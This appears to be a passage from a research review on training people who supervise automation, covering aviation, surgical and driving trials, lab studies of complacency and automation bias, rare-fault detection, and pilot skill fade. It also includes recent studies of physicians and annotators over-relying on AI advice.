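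This approach takes a lot of work. The first study took four years, and much of the effort went into rewriting a large set of procedures. The FAA's *Advanced Crew Resource Management (ACRM)* manual explains how airlines can develop the procedures and put them into use. Incalcaterra and Holt (1999), in *Pilot evaluations of ACRM programs*, also asked pilots for their views, but regarded attitudes as an indirect measure that complemented the more direct ones.

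### ESSAI

The European Union paid for a trial that trained awareness more directly. Hörmann, Soll and colleagues (2003), in *ESSAI*, recruited 32 Airbus pilots from three European airlines and paired them into 16 crews. The pilots averaged about 6,300 flying hours. Each crew flew one simulated flight before training and another afterwards.

Eight crews took a one-day course. They studied the main ideas on a DVD, applied them in a game of finding their way to a goal in the training room, and flew two simulator scenarios followed by a debriefing. The other eight crews had an ordinary simulator session, in which a crew flies a realistic airline flight and deals with problems along the way.

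Two raters graded the crews on 18 events in the first test flight and 21 in the second. The three grades for awareness were noticing an event, understanding it and thinking ahead. Most of the crews that took the course moved up from understanding to thinking ahead, while the comparison crews stayed at understanding. The clearest improvement was in the briefing before descent. The groups also differed on the pre-flight briefing, but only because the comparison crews got worse. Mumaw and colleagues think the course may have protected crews against losing interest, but the drop in score could also be due to the two flights containing different events.

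The course had less effect on how crews managed threats such as bad weather, high ground and disruptive passengers. Both groups improved, and the trained group's extra gain was not statistically significant. The trained pilots' questionnaire scores rose for managing information, performing routine tasks automatically and working with others. Their scores did not rise significantly for managing attention or ignoring distractions, which fits Mumaw and colleagues' doubts about training attention.

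The trial evaluated the course at the behaviour level, but its grades are open to bias. One rater was the instructor running the simulator, and the other was the psychologist in charge of the experiment, who almost certainly knew which crews had taken the course. The raters settled disagreements by discussion, so the final grades don't show how often they initially agreed. Crews who have just learned to say what they expect will also sound more aware, even if they understand no more than before.

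The trial was also small, with eight crews in each group. At that size, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations, which would be very large for a one-day course. Detecting half a standard deviation as reliably would take about 64 crews in each group. Testing every crew before and after training improves the chance of detecting an effect, but the trial could still have missed a useful effect on threat management. Small trials that do find a significant effect also tend to overestimate its size.

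Hörmann and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the course minimised loss of situation awareness. The project's final report, *Enhanced Safety through Situation Awareness Integration in training* (Hoermann, Soll and colleagues, 2006), describes the programme as "validated". The trial included one test flight after training, so it supports the narrower claim that experienced crews plan and brief better shortly after such a course.

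The measured benefit of a special course also depends on what the comparison group was taught. In a study published by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), observers of airline training sessions found that instructors concentrated on technical and procedural matters and rarely discussed monitoring, diagnosis or situation awareness. If the ordinary sessions in other trials were similar, some of the special course's advantage may come simply from covering these subjects.

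### Shorter and cheaper courses

Employers without a full simulator could use classroom training, which Robinson (2000) tested by giving eight airline crews a one-day course on situation awareness and managing errors. The course emphasised briefings and thinking ahead during quiet periods. Raters then scored these crews and 35 untrained crews on a simulated flight with three test events. The trained crews scored 96% for anticipating what would happen next, and the untrained crews scored 76%. Mumaw and colleagues report that British Airways kept the main material in its training, but they found few details of the research and thought it unclear how Robinson had combined the scores. The trial is encouraging, but it is hard to know how far to rely on the 20-point difference.

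Kearns tested whether people need to handle the controls during training. She randomly assigned 36 private pilots, with an average of 165 flying hours, to three groups of 12. Two groups took a 90-minute course on awareness and workload. One of these groups flew the practice scenarios with a control yoke and pedals, while the other watched videos of the same scenarios and imagined flying. The third group had no training.

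All 36 pilots then flew a realistic simulator. Kearns measured awareness by stopping the flight, hiding the displays and asking questions about the situation, so the scores didn't depend on a rater's impression. Both trained groups did much better than the untrained one, by 1.5 standard deviations for the pilots who had imagined flying and slightly less for those who had used the controls. Neither course helped pilots manage their workload. With only 12 pilots in each group, the trial was too small to establish that watching is as good as practising, but the results suggest that recorded plant trends are worth trying as training material.

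Potter (2011) tested a narrower kind of training, a half-hour web course on a rule for preventing altitude deviations. The rule requires the monitoring pilot to call out when the aircraft is 500, 200 and 100 feet from its target altitude. Eleven of 22 helicopter pilots took the course. In a simulator afterwards, they made more of these calls than the other 11 but did not have fewer or smaller altitude deviations, though a larger trial might have found a difference. Counting only the calls would have made the course look successful.

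### Scan patterns and component skills

Attempts to train where people look have had poor results. Bellenkes (1999) used cues to teach less experienced pilots an expert's pattern of looking at the instruments. The pilots did not control the aircraft any better, and they stopped following the pattern when the cues disappeared. In a later experiment, people who had never flown learned how the controls affect the aircraft, including the delayed effects, and did much better than the pilots in two earlier experiments. Because the groups were in separate experiments and not the same trial, this is only weak evidence that a mental model is more useful than a scanning pattern.

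Froger and colleagues (2018) tried something simpler, training people not to stare at one display for more than two seconds. During six two-minute sessions, one group's display went blank after two seconds, while another group saw a cue but could keep looking. Neither method improved performance on the tasks. A day later, the group whose display had gone blank broke the two-second rule less often than the control group. The tasks were far simpler than watching a flight deck, and nobody tested whether the habit carried over.

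Bolstad and colleagues divided awareness into component skills, such as using checklists, switching between tasks and planning for contingencies. In three experiments, they trained private pilots in these skills and compared them with pilots who spent the time learning something else. They asked the pilots 15 questions about the situation in each experiment. The trained group improved significantly more on five of the 45 questions, and the comparison group on two. At a 5% significance level, about two significant differences would be expected by chance. Flying performance did not improve, and the comparison group did better on the only measure where the groups differed.

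Mumaw and colleagues point out that the pilots may not have learned the component skills well enough, or that other skills may have limited their performance. Either way, an employer cannot assume that practising component skills will improve overall performance.

### Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers' work is closer to that of control-room operators, but there is less evidence from trials. Knecht, Muehlethaler and Elfering (2016) built a course with 21 scenarios based on critical incidents that controllers had described. Controllers who took the course rated it useful and realistic, but Mumaw and colleagues found no test of the controllers' performance.

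Vu and colleagues studied the order in which people learn to control traffic by hand and with newer automated tools. Trainees did better when they learned manual control before the tools than when they learned both together, and the slower learners gained most. The study designs were complex, and Mumaw and colleagues consider the results exploratory. The results are still relevant to Bainbridge's worry about operators who have never run a plant by hand.

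Kim (2018) tested feedback in a two-day simulation in which about 30 people, probably students, identified aircraft and issued warnings. Those who learned how their judgements of their own performance compared with their actual results improved more at identifying aircraft than the others. The experiment supports asking reviewers to record their confidence before they hear an outcome, although it measured learning within the course, not performance at work.

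### Surgical teams and new drivers

Hospitals and road-safety agencies have carried out larger trials, some of which measured harm. McCulloch and colleagues (2009) trained 54 of the 85 staff involved in two kinds of operation. They attended three three-hour classroom sessions, followed by three months of coaching during real work. Observers watched 48 operations before the course and 62 after it. Teams made fewer technical errors after the course and scored higher on non-technical skills overall, but not on situation awareness. Operations were no shorter, and patients did not leave hospital sooner. The study had no untrained comparison group, so other changes at the hospital might explain the improvement.

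The US Veterans Health Administration trained surgical teams on a much larger scale, and Neily and colleagues (2010) studied deaths after more than 180,000 operations at 108 of its hospitals. Annual mortality fell by 18% at the 74 hospitals that had trained their teams and by 7% at the 34 that had not yet done so. This is weaker evidence that training saves lives than it first appears, because the trained hospitals started with a higher adjusted rate, about 17 deaths per 1,000 operations against 15, and both groups finished at about 14. Some of the larger fall may therefore have been a return towards the average. The programme also introduced briefings and checklists, so its effect was not due to teaching alone.

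Brady and colleagues (2013) examined 80 unsafe emergency transfers of children from ordinary wards to intensive care, and identified five warning signs in the records that staff had not recognised. The hospital then taught staff about the signs, gave them a decision aid and added regular team discussions of patients at risk. Unsafe transfers fell by almost half within a year. Like Advanced CRM, the programme combined training with changes to the work itself.

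Hospital researchers have also compared teaching methods. Hänsel and colleagues (2012) found that simulator practice improved awareness, while a course in non-technical skills without a simulator did not. Lee Chang and colleagues (2017) found simulation better than a lecture, but the simulator group trained for five hours and the lecture group for two. Randomised trials are uncommon. Only four of the 23 studies in a 2013 review of non-technical training for surgeons were randomised.

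Non-technical skills training has become more common even without better evidence for it. Rasmussen, Langdalen and colleagues (2019), in *Training and assessment of non-technical skills in Norwegian helicopter emergency services*, found that the share of air-ambulance doctors who had practised situation awareness in a simulator in the previous year rose from 48% in 2011 to 70% in 2015. They cite studies in which team training improved outcomes in surgery and childbirth, but describe the evidence on teaching methods as limited.

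The trial with the clearest measure of harm involved new drivers. Thomas and colleagues (2016) studied more than 5,000 newly licensed young drivers in California. Some took a 17-minute computer course. They watched nine clips, clicked where a hidden hazard might appear and then received an explanation. Over the following year, young men who had taken the course had 23% fewer crashes than those who had not. The course had no significant effect on young women. Nobody has a good explanation for this difference, so the trial needs to be repeated.

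Even so, training for supervisors of machines could use this course's approach, which was to concentrate on cases that experienced drivers recognise and beginners miss, and to tell trainees what they had missed. In other driving research, neither lectures alone nor passively watching hazards helped.

### Training for surprise

Kearns's and Robinson's trainees expected a test, but a fault at work may come unexpectedly. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested the effect of surprise by giving 18 airline pilots three emergencies that they had to practise regularly: a stall, wind shear and an engine failure on take-off. When the emergencies appeared as they usually did in training, the pilots responded correctly and in similar ways. When they came unexpectedly, the pilots' responses were less appropriate and varied widely. The pilots had learned the responses but had little practice at recognising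 when to use them, which is the weakness investigators criticised after Air France 447.

To test a remedy, Landman and colleagues (2018) trained twenty pilots to handle control problems in an unfamiliar aircraft. Ten practised in a predictable order, and the other ten met the problems in varied situations without knowing which was next. The second group took longer to identify the problems during training, but did better when a new situation later surprised both groups. Judging the two courses by performance during practice would therefore have favoured the less effective one. The sample was small, but the result supports introducing faults at unpredictable moments in the control-room exercises described above.

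Surprises that develop slowly may need more than a short course. In *Training Sensemaking for the Modern Flight Deck* (2017, revised in 2026), Mohrmann and Field report an experiment from about 2015 on a six-step strategy for confusing failures. Crews were to steady the aircraft, deal with immediate threats and make a short-term plan, then cycle between diagnosing the problem, acting on it and planning for the longer term. Earlier experiments had suggested that crews did poorly when they rushed to land before they understood the problem.

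The test flight was deliberately difficult. The oil in one engine overheated, and then, after a lightning strike, the other engine could produce only idle or very high thrust under manual control. The automatic thrust system still worked in some modes, but not in the most common ones. Storms were approaching the departure airport. The aircraft had fuel for several hours, so the crew had time to think.

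Fourteen crews provided complete data. Three had no training in the strategy, seven had a two-hour session and a reference card, and four had the training plus a new display of risks and options. The training alone did not produce the intended behaviour, and crews sometimes did the opposite. Crews with the display planned more for contingencies. The groups did not clearly differ on a list of 30 desirable decisions and actions.

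With groups of three, seven and four crews, the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. The display was built into only one of the two simulators, so its effect is hard to separate from differences between the sites. The result still fits the comparison at the major airline, where crews gained little from a sequence they had to remember for themselves. The teaching lasted two hours, which is not much time to replace habits from years of flying.

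### Whether training changes more than talk

The table lists improvements in awareness or behaviour alongside outcomes for the flight, patient or driver. Simulator performance counts as behaviour.

| Trial | Highest level measured | Awareness or behaviour | Flight, patient or driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced CRM | Behaviour, across a fleet | Better grades after a year | No accident measure |
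| ESSAI | Behaviour | Better planning and briefing | No clear extra gain in managing threats |
| Robinson | Behaviour | Better anticipation | Better scores for managing errors |
| Kearns | Behaviour | Better awareness | No gain in managing workload |
| Potter | Behaviour | More call-outs | No fewer altitude deviations |
| Bellenkes (scan training) | Behaviour | Scan did not last | No better control |
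| Bolstad | Behaviour | Few gains | No better flying |
| McCulloch | Results | Better teamwork, same awareness | Fewer technical errors, same length of stay |
| Veterans hospitals | Results | Not the main measure | Larger fall in deaths, from a higher start |
| California drivers | Results | Not the main measure | 23% fewer crashes among men only |

Sceptics can argue that much of this training teaches people to say what raters reward. ESSAI's clearest gains were in briefings, and Potter's pilots called out more altitudes without flying more accurately. The eye-tracking experiment by Björklund and colleagues showed how call-outs can mislead raters, and raters who know which crews have taken the course may score those crews even more generously.

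Supporters can reply that Kearns tested knowledge directly and still found a large gain, and that the Advanced CRM crews did better a year later. The failures were mostly attempts to train eye movements, attention or isolated skills, and research on attention gives little reason to expect such training to work. Talking more can also be valuable in itself, as United 173 and Marshall suggest.

On balance, the evidence suggests that training improves behaviour, at least in the short term. The evidence that it reduces accidents is much weaker. The most convincing improvements came where the employer also changed procedures, aids or routines, as in Advanced CRM and Brady's hospital, so a course on its own will probably achieve less.

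Airlines cannot easily test whether this training works by counting accidents. The Flight Safety Foundation (1990) published a research plan to compare incidents before and after training, on the grounds that accidents were too infrequent to measure crew performance. If an accident happens once in a million flights and training halves the rate, a trial would need roughly 47 million flights in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Incidents are more common, but a crew that has learned to speak up may also report more of them, which would make good training look harmful.

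Much of the aviation research is also old, with most of the trials on awareness dating from the 1990s and early 2000s. Pilots, aircraft and ordinary training have changed since then. One of the largest projects ended when aviation priorities changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A literature review on the Civil Aviation Authority's website lists gaps in knowledge that include the evaluation of pilot training and ways of making training realistically stressful.

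Mumaw and colleagues did not cover shipping, process plants or nuclear power, so their conclusions apply to control rooms only by analogy. A plant with several shift teams could run a useful trial by randomizing the order in which teams take the course. Each team would face an unannounced fault in the simulator before and after the course, and the simulator would record how far the valve had opened when somebody spoke up and when somebody cut the feed. Neither measurement needs a rater, but for any that do, the plant could send recordings to instructors at another site without telling them which teams had been trained.

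## Laboratory experiments on over-reliance

The trials above mostly tested whether crews kept track of a situation. Laboratory researchers have studied the narrower question of whether people check the advice of an automated aid that is nearly always right, and whether training makes them check it more.

### How over-reliance arises

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an aid's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. A complacent operator can go for months without making an error, because skipping a check does no harm while the aid is right. Researchers use these terms differently. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues use "automation bias" for the effect of wrong advice and "complacency" for the effect of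 missing advice.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes how good advice could produce complacency. Each correct recommendation raises the operator's trust, so she puts less effort into checking the next one. When nothing goes wrong, she is rewarded for saving effort and checks even less.

Skipping some checks is reasonable. Suppose an aid is right 99 times in 100 and a check takes two minutes. Someone who checks everything spends 200 minutes to find one error, which is worthwhile only if the error would cause more than 200 minutes of extra work. The operator becomes complacent when she skips checks that are worth making, and she has little warning from experience because the serious error has not happened yet.

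A supervisor's other tasks compete for her attention. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer, manage fuel and watch an automated engine monitor that sometimes failed. The volunteers caught about a third of the failures when the monitor's reliability was constant and about four-fifths when it varied. When watching the monitor was their only task, they caught most of the failures.

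A supervisor's mind may wander even when there is no other task to do. Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in Flight*, interrupted 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator to ask what they were thinking about. With more automation, the pilots spent more time thinking ahead about the flight (56% of answers, against 29% with less automation). But when the flight was going to plan, 21% of their thoughts had nothing to do with it, compared with 7% when it was going badly. The pilots knew they would be asked about their thoughts repeatedly, so their minds may wander more on an ordinary flight.

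In *Vigilance Impossible* (2015), Casner and Schooler found that pilots also missed things they were supposed to monitor because they were working diligently on other flight tasks. Telling these pilots to concentrate would not help, because they were already concentrating on those tasks.

### Trainees who see wrong advice

A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology has run a series of experiments on whether training can reduce over-reliance. Participants supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system that automatically keeps oxygen, pressure and other values within limits. When a valve sticks or a sensor fails, an automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. Participants can check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, which each stay visible for only ten seconds. The computer records the clicks, so the researchers can see how much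 of the relevant evidence each participant looked at before accepting the advice.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used this method with 24 participants. During training, the aid occasionally gave one group wrong diagnoses, while the other group was only told that it could fail. The group that had experienced failures checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but still did not check everything. Towards the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the participants who accepted it tended to be those who had been checking least. According to Reichenbach and colleagues, the share of participants who followed wrong advice ranged from about 20% to 75% across this experiment and two similar ones.

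Their own experiment was larger, with 88 engineering students. All of them first learned to diagnose seven faults without the aid and had to pass a test, so they were able to catch a wrong diagnosis. The experimenters told them to check every diagnosis the aid gave. For half of the students, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. After either five or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave everyone a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure followed this wrong diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had seen one (5%).

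The early failure also had a lasting effect on checking. Over the next two hours, students who had experienced it looked at 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% for the others. Trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and recovered only partly. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) likewise found that failures affect users more strongly than reliable performance does. This is encouraging for trainers, because a few failures may offset a lot of uneventful experience.

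The results support only part of the explanation for complacency. Trust rose while the aid kept working, but students did not check significantly less over time. A longer run of correct advice also did not make them more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. Six of 22 followed it after five correct diagnoses, and three of 22 followed it after 20. Two hours may be too short for checking habits to decay. The difference between 20% and 5% is also based on only 11 people who made the error.

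Five of those 11 had looked at every reading they needed. When the experimenters stopped the simulation and questioned them, four seemed to have little or no awareness of what they had seen. The fifth apparently noticed the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. A rule requiring operators to open certain screens before accepting a diagnosis would not have prevented any of these five errors. A procedure could instead require operators to write down the two readings that would disprove the diagnosis and state whether those readings are consistent with it. This is harder to do absent-mindedly, but the experiment did not test it.

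### Trainees who see missed faults

An aid can also fail by missing a fault. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, on the same kind of spacecraft simulation. They told all the students that the aid might fail and should be checked. In training, one group worked with an aid that missed two of ten faults. The students recorded every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how they had done. Without this feedback, a student who overlooked both missed faults would have thought the aid was perfect. For the other group, the aid detected all ten faults.

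The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| Measure | Had seen missed faults | Had only heard a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests per minute while the aid showed no fault | 19 | 14 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 18% | 22% |
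| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The warning had little effect by itself, since four in five of the people who received only a warning overlooked the first fault that the system missed. By the second, they did nearly as well as the other group, so they had learned about as much from one failure during the test as the others had from two in training. The benefit of the training was therefore that trainees made their first mistake where it did no harm, whereas in a real plant the first missed fault might cause an accident.

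But seeing missed faults did not protect people from wrong advice. About three-quarters of each group followed the wrong diagnosis. The students who rejected it had looked at 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. Bahner and colleagues note that the reverse also seemed to hold in a 2006 study from their laboratory, where participants who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

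Sauer and colleagues tested people a week after training, a more realistic interval. Each participant had trained with an aid that was reliable, sometimes misdiagnosed faults, or sometimes missed them. In a three-hour test, they encountered both kinds of failure. Automation bias was very high when people who had trained with missed faults received a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults did. By the end of the test, the differences in trust that the training had produced were gone.

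One possible explanation is that trainees learn only about the kind of failure they experience. A trainee whose aid has twice missed a fault learns to keep watching when it gives no warning. But she has also seen that whenever the aid identified a fault, it was right, so she has reason to believe it next time. Training that includes only missed faults may therefore leave operators too trusting of the advice they receive.

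Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover each of the aid's functions and the ways each can fail. For a control room with a leak-detection system, for example, an instructor would need at least three kinds of exercise: a leak with no alarm, an alarm with the wrong location or cause, and an alarm with no leak. Operators also need plenty of exercises in which the system is right. If they learn to distrust it in general, they will spend time on needless checks and may ignore good advice.

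### Experts and the limits of instruction

Parasuraman and Manzey reached a more pessimistic conclusion than these experiments suggest. They found that both experts and beginners show complacency, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that automation bias affects experts, occurs in teams as well as individuals, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". A second person is therefore not a reliable safeguard, especially if both people look at the aid's answer first.

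The two positions are compatible if "prevented" means eliminated. In the 2010 experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, an early failure cut the share of people who followed wrong advice by about three-quarters, but two people still followed it. The experiment also covered only one kind of failure in a single session, and Sauer's results suggest that the effect does not transfer well. The evidence suggests that warnings achieve little and that experiencing failures helps people with the kinds of failure they have experienced. An employer who needs nearly every error caught cannot rely on either.

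Expertise seems to reduce over-reliance somewhat, at least in radiology. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were right, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced classified about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%. Studies of pilots have not consistently found that experience helps, and in one, the more experienced pilots were more likely to miss problems that the automation had not flagged.

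### How far the spacecraft experiments apply

The participants in the Berlin experiments were mostly engineering students in their twenties who had known the system for a few days. No lives were at stake, and the students received the same payment whatever they decided. Professionals might check more because they have more to lose and know their systems better. However, years of experience with reliable automation, production targets, and colleagues who may resent delays could lead them to check less.

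The high failure rates in these experiments are a bigger problem. In the missed-fault experiment, the aid failed on three of 14 faults in 100 minutes. Real alarm systems can run for months between failures, and a supervisor may never knowingly see one. The experiments therefore show how people respond, soon after training, to an aid that fails fairly often, but not how long the effect of seeing the aid fail in training would last if it then gave correct advice for a year.

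### Why people miss rare faults

Research on visual search has examined low failure rates more directly. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among overlapping objects, in images loosely resembling X-rays of luggage. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. The images were no harder when tools were rare, so the rarity itself raised the miss rate.

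Some of these misses may occur because someone who has pressed "nothing there" many times in a row presses it again just as she sees the target. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, the effect of rarity largely disappeared. However, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still missed many rare targets in more complex luggage images, even when they could correct themselves.

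The effect also occurs among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) mixed mammograms with known results into the ordinary workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, but only 12% when they read the same images in a set where half showed cancer.

A follow-up by Wolfe and colleagues (2007) helps explain the difference. When targets were rare, volunteers could still distinguish them from other items equally well, but they used a higher threshold for reporting one, so they missed more targets and gave fewer false alarms. Lowering the threshold can greatly increase the share of targets caught without any improvement in skill. In the theoretical paper *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) calculate that a reviewer who catches 21.5% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5% would catch 50.6%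 at a rate of 20%.

A higher threshold is a mistake when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of getting volunteers to lower their threshold, and most failed. One that worked was a short period of practice in which targets were common and volunteers learned after each image whether they were right. The volunteers kept the lower threshold for a while after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

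### Inserting known faults into real work

Airports do something similar during normal work with threat image projection, software that adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of passengers' real bags. The screener gets a message identifying the test when she flags the picture or as soon as she lets the bag through. Supervisors can use the results to decide who needs more training.

This fixes the feedback problem described earlier, because the screener learns about her misses while she still remembers the image. It also makes faults more common, so she has a reason to keep looking on a shift when every passenger is harmless.

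Faults can remain rare even after some are inserted. The supervisor in the earlier example checks 50 cases a day, and about one in every 1,000 has a real fault. One inserted fault a day gives her about 20 times as many faults to find, but still only about 2% of her cases contain one. Wolfe and colleagues found high miss rates at that level. In addition to the inserted faults, she would probably benefit from a short practice set with many faults at the start of some shifts.

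Inserted faults also have limits that no increase in frequency will remove:

- They cover only the faults that somebody thought to include. A screener can score well on the images in the library and miss a new type of bomb.
- People may learn to recognise the insertion itself, such as an edge that looks too sharp, instead of the fault.
- The employer still does not know how many real faults get through. Catching 80% of the tests means catching 80% of real faults only if the tests are equally difficult.
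- About 20 of every 21 faults that the supervisor in the example meets are tests, so she may assume that a real one is a test too. The procedure should therefore have her respond in full before she finds out which it was.

An image inserted into an X-ray scan tests only part of an airport screener's job. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. These attempts also tested body scanners and hand searches, so the result does not measure how well screeners read X-rays. An employer who wants to know whether a fault would get through needs to send some test cases through the entire process, including the decision to stop work.

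Tests in a plant should not create a real hazard. An instructor can insert a false reading only where operators' responses to it cannot cause danger, which often means using a simulator or a copy of recorded data. Testing people who review documents is easier, as long as someone removes every inserted error before the document is sent out.

### Wrong advice from current AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases with advice from GPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

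The physicians who received only correct advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the wrong advice affected only the three cases that contained it, the difference on those cases was about twice as large.

The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because all the physicians had taken it. There was also no group without AI, so part of the difference between the two groups may come from correct advice helping the first rather than wrong advice harming the second. The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice, which agrees with Parasuraman and Manzey's review. A better trial would randomly assign physicians to see and discuss planted errors during training, as in the Berlin experiments, and test them some weeks later.

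Workload also affects how well people check current AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people review AI-generated suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to correct the errors they found accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who favoured it. An employer could therefore try having someone else make the corrections, so that reviewers do not create more work for themselves each time they find an error.

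Over-reliance on language models is probably harder to train away than over-reliance on the aid in the spacecraft simulation. That aid chose from a short list of faults, and participants could disprove a wrong diagnosis by checking a few known readings. A language model can give almost any answer, along with fluent reasons for it, and there may be no agreed set of facts to check. A physician who reads the model's argument before forming her own opinion may also struggle to think of alternatives. If training protects people only against the kinds of failure they have seen, as in the Berlin experiments, a course on language models would have to include many kinds and change whenever a new model fails differently. More reliable models make training harder, because users see fewer errors in ordinary work.

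Training also addresses only some of the causes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, groups the influences on automation bias under users, technical design and organisations. A course can change what users know and how much they trust the system, but it can't give them more time per case or make the system show its evidence.

Gan and Gan propose measuring over-reliance by testing how many errors reviewers detect, and they distinguish people who defer to an aid from people who no longer have the skill to find the error. Suppose an employer plants 60 comparable errors in a reviewer's work, 30 without any AI assessment and 30 that the AI has marked as correct. If she catches 24 of the first 30 and 15 of the second 30, the AI's assessment has lowered her detection rate from 80% to 50%. With so few cases, the true drop could be between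 about 7 and 53 points, so the employer should pool results from several reviewers before changing the process. If she catches only 15 in each set, the AI's assessment doesn't explain her missed errors, and she needs practice at finding errors herself.

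## How skills fade and how much practice keeps them

A reviewer who misses errors even when no AI has marked the work may have lost the skill through disuse or never learned it. Automation can weaken three separate abilities: manual skill, such as keeping an aircraft on its approach path; the thinking that goes with it, such as knowing where the aircraft is and what should happen next; and checking work without an automated aid. Practice that maintains one may do little for the others.

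Early research dealt with people who had stopped practising altogether. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots still handled the controls surprisingly well, but their thinking skills, such as recalling procedures, calculating and recognising abnormal situations, had deteriorated significantly. According to Gan and Gan, a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues similarly found that people lose cognitive and accuracy-based skills faster than physical ones.

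A supervisor is in a different position because she spends each workday watching a machine do what she once did. Following it closely might preserve her skills. Researchers have tested this mainly on airline pilots.

### Hand skill

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 Boeing 747 pilots fly a simulator with the autopilot, by hand with a flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer), and by hand from the basic instruments alone. All had practised flying on basic instruments in their original training, but only two still did so even occasionally. Eleven sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on.

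Most of the pilots' flying was still sound. They made few large errors on the final approach, and when they strayed from the path they noticed quickly and abandoned the landing. They had more trouble in the busy minutes after an abandoned landing. In one of the two hand-flying conditions, they missed 12 of 32 target speeds by more than 10 knots during this period. Casner and colleagues describe the pilots as rusty and recommend some extra practice.

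Two German studies found larger losses. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains averaged about 15,000 flying hours and the first officers about 3,400, but in the previous 30 days the captains had averaged only 3.4 landings and the first officers 16.6. Each pilot returned from a break near the end of a simulated night flight, and the autopilot and flight director failed before the landing. Seven of the 27 captains strayed beyond the limits for a pilot's licence test, compared with two of the 30 first officers. Those failures involve only nine people, but the captains were also much less accurate on average.

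The captains were 20 years older, had left flight school 20 years earlier and flew a much heavier aircraft, so any of these differences might explain the result. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, separated some of these differences by testing 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups: captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet predicted accuracy best, and recent practice mattered more than total experience or time since flight school. Seniority alone therefore doesn't explain the gap, though long-haul and short-haul pilots differ in more than practice.

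These findings are compatible with Casner's. He and his colleagues counted an error on the approach only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while the German researchers used the stricter licensing limit. A pilot whose flying had declined from precise to adequate would pass Casner's test but might fail the German one. Casner's pilots were also volunteers, who may have been more confident of their flying than most, whereas the airline assigned nearly all the pilots in the smaller German study to take part.

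### The thinking behind the flying

Casner's pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route for them. None had practised this recently. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the radio beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. They had trouble keeping track of the flight:

- Four pilots failed to start a descent that they had read on the chart and said aloud.
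- Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, by two nautical miles or more.
- Three went below the minimum altitude.
- Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

Only one pilot finished without any of the errors that the researchers were counting.

The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly switching off the warnings that would normally alert pilots to them. Nearly every pilot said that something was wrong, but many did not follow this up. When the altimeter lagged, five of the 16 pilots did not compare it with the other altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Half of them set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who said they practised puzzling indications in their airline's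 regular training did no better, perhaps because they had practised only a few familiar faults.

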